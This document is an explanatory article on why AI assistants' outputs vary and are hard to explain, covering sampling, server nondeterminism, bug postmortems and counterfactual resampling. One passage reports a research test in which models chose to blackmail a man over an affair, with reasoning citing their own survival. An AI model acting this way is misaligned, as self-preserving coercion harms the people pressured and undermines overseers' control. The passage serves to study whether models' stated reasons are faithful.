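# Why an AI assistant's behaviour is hard to explain, and why it gets harder when the assistant acts in the world

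## How an AI assistant produces an answer, and what it means to explain one

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, often many billions of them, come from training on examples. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. The model only computes these probabilities, and the assistant produces a full answer, such as a recipe or a thousand lines of code, by repeating that computation many times.

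### One token at a time

Suppose someone types "Suggest a dinner for tonight". The assistant's software puts the request into a longer text, usually after instructions from the company that runs the service, and passes that text to the model. The model returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the end of the text, and passes the longer text to the model again. According to Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of course notes on text generation, this loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-text token or the answer reaches a maximum length. The text the model receives at each step is called its context.

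The probabilities start out as raw scores, one per token. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Suppose the answer so far is "How about some", and only three tokens could come next: "pasta" with a score of 2, "soup" with 1 and "curry" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99.

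| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| soup | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| curry | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Pasta goes from 2.7 times as likely as soup to 7.4 times as likely, although the model's scores have not changed. At temperature zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. The resulting answer may not be the most likely one overall. Finding that answer would mean searching a space of texts that grows exponentially with their length, as the Columbia notes point out, so taking the best token at each step is an approximation that takes less computation. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. When a setting called top-p is 0.9, the software keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least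 90%. In the example at temperature 1, pasta and soup together make 91%, so curry is excluded.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling, but in practice some variation remains because the servers introduce small numerical differences. Users also cannot always choose this setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error for any request that sets a non-default temperature or top-p.

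Each draw also affects the ones after it. Once the model has drawn "soup", it computes the next probabilities from "How about some soup", which makes "with crusty bread" more likely and "carbonara" very unlikely. Two people who send the same request can therefore get answers that open with the same words, differ at one token, and have little in common after that.

A single token can change a model's final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They took one answer per question and went through it token by token. At each position they swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and let the model finish the answer 30 times from each. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first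 33 tokens, the most frequent final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, the text named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and from there the continuations settled on her. When "Robin" replaced "Mia", the final answers were quite different. Tokens that seem less important than a name can also matter. In one arithmetic answer, the result depended on whether an opening bracket or the word "by" came next.

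A statistical test found at least one such abrupt shift in 63% of the answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of those to exam questions from many subjects, and none of those to a coin-flip task. The test covered only 30 questions per task and a single old model, so these percentages do not carry over to current assistants. The mechanism does, but newer models usually write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought, where they can return to a point they missed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deleted sentences from such reasoning and found that the models often produced the same idea again later, so some paths that diverge do converge again.

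### When the assistant acts

An agent is a language model in a loop with software tools. The model reasons about the task and requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software builds a prompt from the system's instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it is a tool call, Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt plus the latest tool call and its output, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

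A chatbot that answers one question has all its input before it generates the first token. An agent receives most of its input while it works, and much of it comes from outside. The agent reads a file as it is at that moment, a web search returns that day's results, and a customer can write anything. For each token, the model produces a list of candidates with their probabilities, but nobody has such a list for a customer's next e-mail. A run, which is one complete course of an agent's work on a task, would therefore not be repeatable even with the temperature set to zero and perfectly repeatable servers.

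Each kind of uncertainty adds to the other. Sampling one different word in a search query can fetch a different web page, and the thousands of tokens on that page then influence every later step. Bolin notes that outside tool servers may also change the available tools in the middle of a conversation, which changes the actions the assistant can take.

When the text of a long run passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, that stands in for the conversation so far. The transcript, which is the record of the run's inputs, reasoning, actions and results, may therefore differ from what the model was given.

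### Five questions in one

Back at dinner, the assistant has suggested soup and the person asks why. The question can mean any of the following.

- Which token did the software draw? Soup had a probability of 24.5%, and this time the random number fell in its range.
- What did the servers do? Rounding in their arithmetic may have nudged the scores a little.
- What did the network compute? Between the text and the scores lie the activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and some pattern in them raised the score of "soup".
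- What did training make likely? Millions of recipes, and perhaps the preferences of people who rated the model's earlier answers, put soup among the usual suggestions.
- What in the context mattered? Ten messages earlier the user may have mentioned a sore throat.

All five answers can be true together, but they call for different evidence and mostly for different specialists. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) cover the last three in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Component attribution scores each part of the network for its influence on the output, data attribution scores each training example, and feature attribution scores each piece of the input. The paper argues that separate communities have developed much the same techniques for all three. The simplest is to remove one of these possible causes and see how the output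 changes.

The amount of computation differs enormously. Removing the sore throat from the context takes one more pass through the model. Removing a training example in the same direct way means training the model again without it, and repeating this for each example, so researchers use approximations. Zhang and colleagues also write the output as a fixed function of the input, which omits the random draw and the effects of the servers. For an assistant that samples, an attribution score of this kind can explain why soup had a probability of 24.5%, but not why soup came up on Tuesday and pasta on Wednesday.

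An agent's context often results from its own earlier actions, which need explaining too. If a sentence on a web page explains what the agent did at step 400, we still have to ask why that page was in its context. The reason might be a search at step 380, which in turn depended on the context at that step.

### Explaining one answer, predicting many

If a thousand people asked the assistant in the example the same question at temperature 1, it would suggest soup about 245 times, give or take 14 or so. We can predict that total very well, but not which people will get soup. A complete record of one answer, with the probability of every token in it, is enough to calculate the chance of that exact wording, but not the chance of a soup suggestion, because countless other wordings also suggest soup.

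Some methods study a single text by measuring how often different answers follow from it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) cuts off one written chain of thought at successive points and samples 16 new continuations from each, to estimate how likely each final answer was at that point. These estimates are rough. If two answers are equally likely, 16 samples will often split ten to six, so the method can detect large changes in likelihood but not small ones. The same kind of restarting can also test what would have happened if a sentence had been different, which is called a counterfactual.

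The distinction matters most for rare behaviour. If an assistant does something harmful once in ten thousand conversations, an investigator may find nothing unusual in the conversation where it happened. It may then be more useful to explain why the behaviour occurs at that rate and what would lower it.

### Faithful and plausible

Assistants will also explain themselves fluently and immediately when asked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the distinction that researchers have since used between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output, and it can be one without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation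 that has nothing to do with how the program reached it. They also rule out testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Macar and colleagues studied four models in a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair. Some of the chains of thought that led to blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take for the motive. The researchers took 20 such chains of thought per model, restarted the model 100 times from each sentence, and looked at continuations in which the idea never came back. The mix of outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, hardly changed, so the stated reason, though plausible, had very little effect. Sentences that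 planned the blackmail had more effect. Something like self-preservation may still have played a part, since a tendency inside the network could affect behaviour without any sentence stating it.

If asking people is no good, prediction offers another test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer foresee how the model will answer similar questions. A model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then guess what it will answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

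$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation closes a third of the gap to 100%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped human readers too, by an amount that depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

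Yet between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited "the principle of not taking active measures". When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. But Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so some of the failures they counted may be due to random variation in the models' answers.

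A rule can fit a model's behaviour without describing the computation behind it. If an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, that is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, but not proof. An explanation that looks better is not necessarily more faithful either. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. Guiding them with rationales produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would pick out, but these edits were less faithful because they were worse at changing the verdict.

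Different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating these tests as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than expecting a yes or no. Outsiders often cannot assess even that. Anthropic never releases the raw chain of thought of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, only a summary on request. Anyone who wants to know why one of these models did something must trust that the summary matches the chain of thought and that the chain of thought matches the computation.

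## One prompt run a thousand times: randomness from the servers

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a model given the same prompt a thousand times should return the same answer every time. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

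All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from later differences among the answers that said Queens.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do this arithmetic in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

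$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, adding 0.1 to the huge number changes only digits that the format does not keep, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. On the right, the huge numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

The same effect occurs with ordinary numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the other two fours are lost in the same way, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1000, but the second makes 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. A language model's scores are the result of a very large number of such sums.

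### What other people's requests have to do with it

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. To use them efficiently, a server groups several users' requests into a batch and computes the next token for each one at the same time. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when their answers are complete, so the batch size can change in the middle of an answer.

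The batch size affects how the chip divides up its additions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and a row of four numbers to add for each request. With only one request in the batch, the software splits the row so that neither processor is idle, and each adds one pair. With four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows, which it adds from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above, so the same four numbers would add up to 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

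The differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next token is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. If the probability of "eggs" falls by 0.001 and that of "butter" rises by 0.001, "butter" becomes the more likely token, and the rest of the recipe follows from it.

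A near-tie explains why the Feynman answers could split at the 103rd token, but not why they split 992 to 8. That ratio presumably depends on how often the server ran batches whose rounding put "New York City" ahead. If the two continuations were nearly tied, sampling at temperature 1 would have produced them in similar numbers. The count of each answer at temperature zero is therefore a poor measure of how close their probabilities are, because it partly depends on server traffic.

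### Why the older explanation is mostly wrong

Many engineers used to have a different explanation for the variation, and the software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the Thinking Machines post, wrote that he had believed it too (Willison, 2025). In that explanation, a GPU runs thousands of parallel threads, the threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. One type of instruction, the atomic add, does work this way. It guarantees that every thread's result is added to the sum, but not in which order.

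Computing the next token's scores from a text rarely uses atomic adds, however. With a large batch, each processor can add whole rows by itself, and when a row has to be split, the usual software combines the parts in a fixed order. Horace He and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit. They also multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first row in a batch of 2,048. Those two results differed, and repeating the comparison gives the same difference. So a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers. It looks random to a user because the user controls only one of those requests.

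Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute independently confirmed most of this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). Cankaya ran unmodified serving software on rented GPUs and got identical bits whenever the chip type, software, model format and batch size stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The exception was a group of compressed models. One version of Qwen3 8B gave different results on repeated runs because its software used atomic adds. The variation stopped with software that didn't use them, so the older explanation holds for such cases.

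Cankaya also found that only the shape of the batch mattered, not what the other users had written. *DiFR* (2025) describes how the content of other requests could matter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and if each sub-network can take only a limited number of tokens, a token's route can depend on what else is in the batch. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture-of-experts model, but this limit cannot explain its 80 different answers, because every run gave the same answer once He and colleagues fixed the order of addition.

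The variation can change answers as well as wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also matter, and that models which reason at length are affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that such changes moved one small model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points, which could easily reverse a comparison between two models.

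### The fix and its price

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which is called batch invariance. This means rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the GPU. For matrix multiplication, He and colleagues used one configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, was harder because the work for a long text has to be split among several processors. The usual kernels set the number of pieces according to how many processors are free, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

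The repeatable answers were also slower to produce. A test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds on the standard server, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Less than two weeks later, the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, had their own version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. The SGLang version also made answers repeatable above temperature zero. Each request can carry a seed, a number from which the software computes all its "random" draws, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer.

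The slowdown was greater with larger models and several GPUs. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. One user's request for deterministic output can also slow down other users' requests, because the whole batch then has to use the slower kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when a single request in the batch required determinism.

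Two methods from 2026 avoid most of this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and pad each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that the order of addition stays the same. In their example, one step took 19.4 milliseconds on a standard server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with padding. Xin and colleagues fix only the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch, which takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard setup. Neither method makes results match across chip types or software versions.

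By late 2026 the technique was available but far from universal. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation lists the mode as disabled by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still calls it a beta feature that may reduce performance. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, found that with the first vLLM version, none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into both the training and the serving of a leading open model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead after a good deal of work on special kernels.

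DeepSeek's reasons, debugging and training, are typical. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the training software adjusts it according to their scores. If the program that generates the answers rounds numbers differently from the one that makes the adjustments, training can collapse, as it did in one of the Thinking Machines experiments. Customers of commercial assistants get weaker assurances. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results for identical requests, even with a seed.

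The fix also has to be maintained, because new kernels can undo it. Language models now write and optimise GPU kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows model-written code in which the batch size determines how the kernel splits a sum. The paper proposes rejecting any new kernel that fails a test for batch invariance.

### Three bugs that looked like ordinary variation

A real fault is hard to notice when answers vary anyway. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, also from September 2025, describes three server bugs that had made Claude's answers worse since August.

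One was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context of one million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

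Another bug, a misconfiguration on August 25, gave high probabilities to tokens that did not fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug affected the step that picks out the most likely tokens before one is drawn. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that this step sometimes dropped the most likely token, because some of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit, and the two could rank different tokens highest. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate sorting routine, whose output could be entirely wrong when a batch had a particular size and the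 model was set up in a particular way. The errors also depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to any one cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company's tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy.

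By a rough calculation, a standard test had little chance of detecting the misrouting in the first weeks. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its score will vary by about 1.3 percentage points from one set of questions to another by chance alone. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the score drops by about 0.6 points. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

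Batch-invariant servers would have made some of this easier, because engineers could have sent a prompt twice to the same kind of server and treated any difference as a fault. But a server that made the same error every time would pass that check. The check also wouldn't work across the three kinds of chip Anthropic runs Claude on, because their results would not match bit for bit even when all of them work.

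Some of these problems come from changes to the product rather than from the servers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three such changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added an instruction to keep answers short, and introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from its context at every turn in some sessions. The system that runs the model was working normally. Again, Anthropic found the first reports hard to tell from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

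### What a fixed answer conceals

Joshi and colleagues think that identical output is the wrong goal for most purposes. They distinguish three kinds of stability, which the dinner example can illustrate:

- Bitwise determinism means that the same request always returns exactly the same text.
- Distributional reproducibility means that individual answers vary but their frequencies do not, so that soup comes up about 245 times in a thousand this week and next week.
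- Semantic stability means that the wording may change while the substance stays the same. A person with a nut allergy, for instance, never gets a recipe with nuts.

Anthropic's bugs were distributional failures, meaning that they changed how often the model made mistakes. A single answer with a syntax error didn't prove that anything was wrong, because a model that is working properly also makes mistakes.

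*Stochastic CHAOS* mainly argues that a model computes a distribution over possible answers, and that one fixed answer hides the rest of it. An evaluator who sees only the most likely answer to the dinner question will conclude that the assistant recommends pasta. That is harmless, but an evaluator using the same procedure could certify as safe a model that produces dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts. A fixed answer can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because a slightly different wording of the question might change the answer.

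Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four language tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions. They compared one answer at temperature zero with a majority vote over ten sampled answers. With voting, Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy on the reworded questions, compared with 79% to 82% with the single answer. Because the vote used ten answers instead of one, part of the advantage may come from the voting and not from the randomness.

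The argument is strong against judging a model by one answer at temperature zero, but much weaker against batch-invariant servers, which the paper treats as part of the same programme. With different random seeds, such a server can produce a thousand different answers to one prompt and repeat any of them exactly. It removes only the variation from other people's traffic, and the Feynman test suggests that this variation is a bad substitute for sampling. The paper itself accepts deterministic modes for debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and reinforcement learning.

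### What an exact replay gives an investigator

An assistant's answer is easier to explain if it can be reproduced. If a replay matches the recorded answer, that answer came from this model and this input. *DiFR* points out that when outputs are reproducible, an auditor needs to run the model only once and check for equality, instead of judging whether two outputs are similar enough. The replay also recreates the activations, which services do not normally store, so researchers can examine the computation behind the original answer rather than a similar one.

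This does not always require slower servers. Cankaya showed that an operator can reproduce the same rounding later by recording the batch size, one extra whole number, at every step. The operator must also record the chip type, software versions and other settings. If the same chip isn't available, a program can imitate its rounding. Cankaya wrote one that recomputed a small model's full pass on an ordinary processor.

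Replaying an agent's run requires a much longer record. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) emphasises that fixing the seed does not keep a web page from changing or a service from timing out. An investigator has to restore the agent's context, memory and list of tools, and feed it the recorded result of every action. This works as long as the agent repeats its original actions. If the investigator removes a sentence from the context and the agent then searches for something else, the record contains no result for that search.

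Replays with such edits are still useful for studying a single answer, because any difference comes from the edit, not the server's rounding. But one comparison at one seed gives little information about how much the deleted sentence mattered. The sentence may have made soup twice as likely, yet the same random number could still produce soup after the sentence is deleted. Measuring the sentence's effect requires resampling, which means many fresh runs from the same point.

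An exact replay of the Feynman answer would produce "Queens, New York" every time, but it would not explain why the model scored "New York City" almost as highly. That depends on the model's computation and training.

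## What else might it have said? Explaining one draw among many

An exact replay reproduces a model's answer, but explaining that answer usually means finding out what the model would have said if something had been different. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts with a model that is asked "What is your favorite color?" and replies "Blue", then asks what it would have replied to a slightly different prompt.

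At temperature zero, anyone can find out what the assistant would have said to a different prompt by sending it that prompt. With sampling, the reply also depends partly on chance, so one can either keep the random numbers from the original draw and change only the prompt, or draw new ones. These two methods can give very different results, even with the same model and the same probabilities.

### Keeping the same random numbers

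Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, reuse the random numbers behind a model's original reply to find out how it would have continued after a different word. In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new random numbers, the next sentence might be "Thanks for asking." That could be an effect of the new colour or only of the new random numbers. With the original random numbers, the reply continues "It is the color of lavender", which has the same structure as the original.

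To make this possible, they change how the software draws a token. For every token in the vocabulary, the software takes the logarithm of its probability, adds a random number called noise, and picks the token with the largest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \left( \log p_t + u_t \right)$$

In the Gumbel-Max model, the noise $u_t$ comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its own probability $p_t$ and the answers vary just as they did before. The software saves the state of its random number generator at each step so it can recreate the noise for a second run with edited text. Starting both runs from the same seed would not be enough, because the edited text can have a different number of tokens, and the noise would then no longer line up.

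Suppose a model can answer only Blue, Green or Red, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A slightly different prompt changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Here is one possible set of noise values:

| Colour | Noise | Original probability | Original total | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.29 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Green | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
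| Red | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.71 | 0.1 | −1.40 |

Blue has the largest total under the original prompt, and Green has the largest under the new one. So if the noise was recorded, we can determine that the model would have produced Green under the new prompt. If we know only that the model produced Blue, we have to average over all the noise values that would have produced Blue. The new answer is still Blue in 91% of those cases, Green in 9%, and never Red.

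The 91% takes a short calculation. Blue wins under both prompts if it beats each rival under whichever prompt favours that rival more. Green is 0.6 times as likely as Blue under the original prompt and 0.8 times under the new one. Red is 0.4 times as likely, then 0.2 times. With the larger ratio for each rival, the chance that Blue wins both times is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.4} = 0.455$$

Blue wins under the original prompt half the time, and 0.455 divided by 0.5 is 0.91.

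Red gets zero because of a rule called counterfactual stability. In the original draw, Blue's total was larger than Red's. The new prompt leaves Blue's total unchanged and lowers Red's, so Red cannot overtake it. In general, another token can replace the original one only if its probability grows by a larger factor than the original token's does. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the probability of token "A" rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while that of "B" falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the first draw gave "A", the second must too.

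### Drawing again

Beckers (2026) defends the obvious method of sending the new prompt and letting the model draw again. On this view, a language model is truly random, so what it drew after one exact prompt is no evidence of what it would have drawn after any other. Each token's probabilities depend on all the text before it, so changing the prompt makes every later draw a new one. For the three colours, the answer is then the new probabilities of 50% Blue, 40% Green and 10% Red.

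The main objection to keeping the noise is that it adds an assumption about the sampler that the model's probabilities do not support. Ordinary software can also draw a token by picking one random number between 0 and 1, going down a fixed list of tokens, and stopping when their probabilities add up to more than that number. Suppose we keep this number instead of the Gumbel noise. If the list runs Blue, Green, Red, every number that gave Blue before still gives Blue. If the list runs Green, Blue, Red, the numbers from 0.3 to 0.8 gave Blue, and those from 0.3 to 0.4 now give Green, so the answer changes in 20% of those cases. Both versions produce exactly the same probabilities for each prompt as the Gumbel-Max model, but what the model "would have said" depends on the order of the list, which users never see.

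Beckers makes a similar point with a sampler that takes its seed from the clock. If the sampler's details count as part of the model, the most likely answer to the new prompt could depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday.

Keeping the noise also biases the result towards the original answer. Beckers gives an extreme case in which 1,000 possible outputs are equally likely under either of two inputs. If the first output was number 1, the stability rule makes number 1 certain under the other input, whereas a fresh draw would have one chance in a thousand of producing it.

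One can apply the stability rule without Gumbel noise by removing the tokens it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the colour example, this removes Red and splits the total probability between Blue and Green in the ratio 0.5 to 0.4.

| Method | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Stability rule alone | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Fresh draw | 50% | 40% | 10% |

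Most of the difference between 50% and 91% therefore comes from the choice of Gumbel noise, which the stability rule does not require.

I would put the disagreement down to different purposes, and so, largely, does Beckers.

Keeping the sampler's random noise fixed is useful when chance would obscure a comparison. An investigator can change one word in a story and see what else changes, or change the demographic group of a person in the text to look for bias, as Chatzi and colleagues did with two small open models. Follow-up work by the same group uses shared noise to compare models with fewer samples. The method requires control of the sampler, which users of the main commercial assistants do not have. It also does not guarantee stability when the software uses a setting such as top-p.

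A fresh draw works with any assistant. It is also better for a common kind of explanation, which looks for a small change in the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. A bias towards the original answer makes such changes harder to find. Fresh draws can also test whether a model is right about how it would have answered another prompt.

### Looking for the turning point

Resampling can start partway through a response, keeping the text up to that point and having the model write the rest again many times. This is repeated at successive points, counting how often each final answer appears. The counts give a curve for each answer that shows how its probability changed as the text grew, and a sudden jump in the curve marks a turning point.

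The study of GPT-3.5 by Bigelow and colleagues introduced the term "forking token" for a token at which another likely choice would have led to a very different outcome. Besides the answer that depended on the name Mia Sara, they describe a physics question for which the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. But for the first digit of the result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" only 29%. The model wrote 9.8, and from there the wrong answer was nearly certain. Someone who checked the model's confidence only at the end of such an answer would miss how uncertain it had been. In the Mia Sara case, the confidence was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

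The test for abrupt shifts detects only shifts that occurred in the text. A second calculation considers the alternatives that could have been drawn, combining the risk at each token that the sampler would pick one that sharply changes the final answers. The average chance of completing an answer without such a draw ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. It was 20% for the coin-flip task, even though none of those answers contained an abrupt shift. These estimates are rough because more probable continuations are weighted more heavily and a few texts can dominate the result.

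### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied whole sentences rather than individual tokens. The researchers used a small reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences.

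For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote something else in its place. They left out cases in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. The importance of a sentence $S$ is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

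The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Sentences that set out a plan or went back to question an earlier step had the most influence. Bogdan and colleagues call influential sentences thought anchors. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, makes calculations look most important, because a forced answer needs the number that a calculation supplies. Resampling attributes more influence to the plan, since once the model has written a plan, it may carry out the calculation in almost every continuation.

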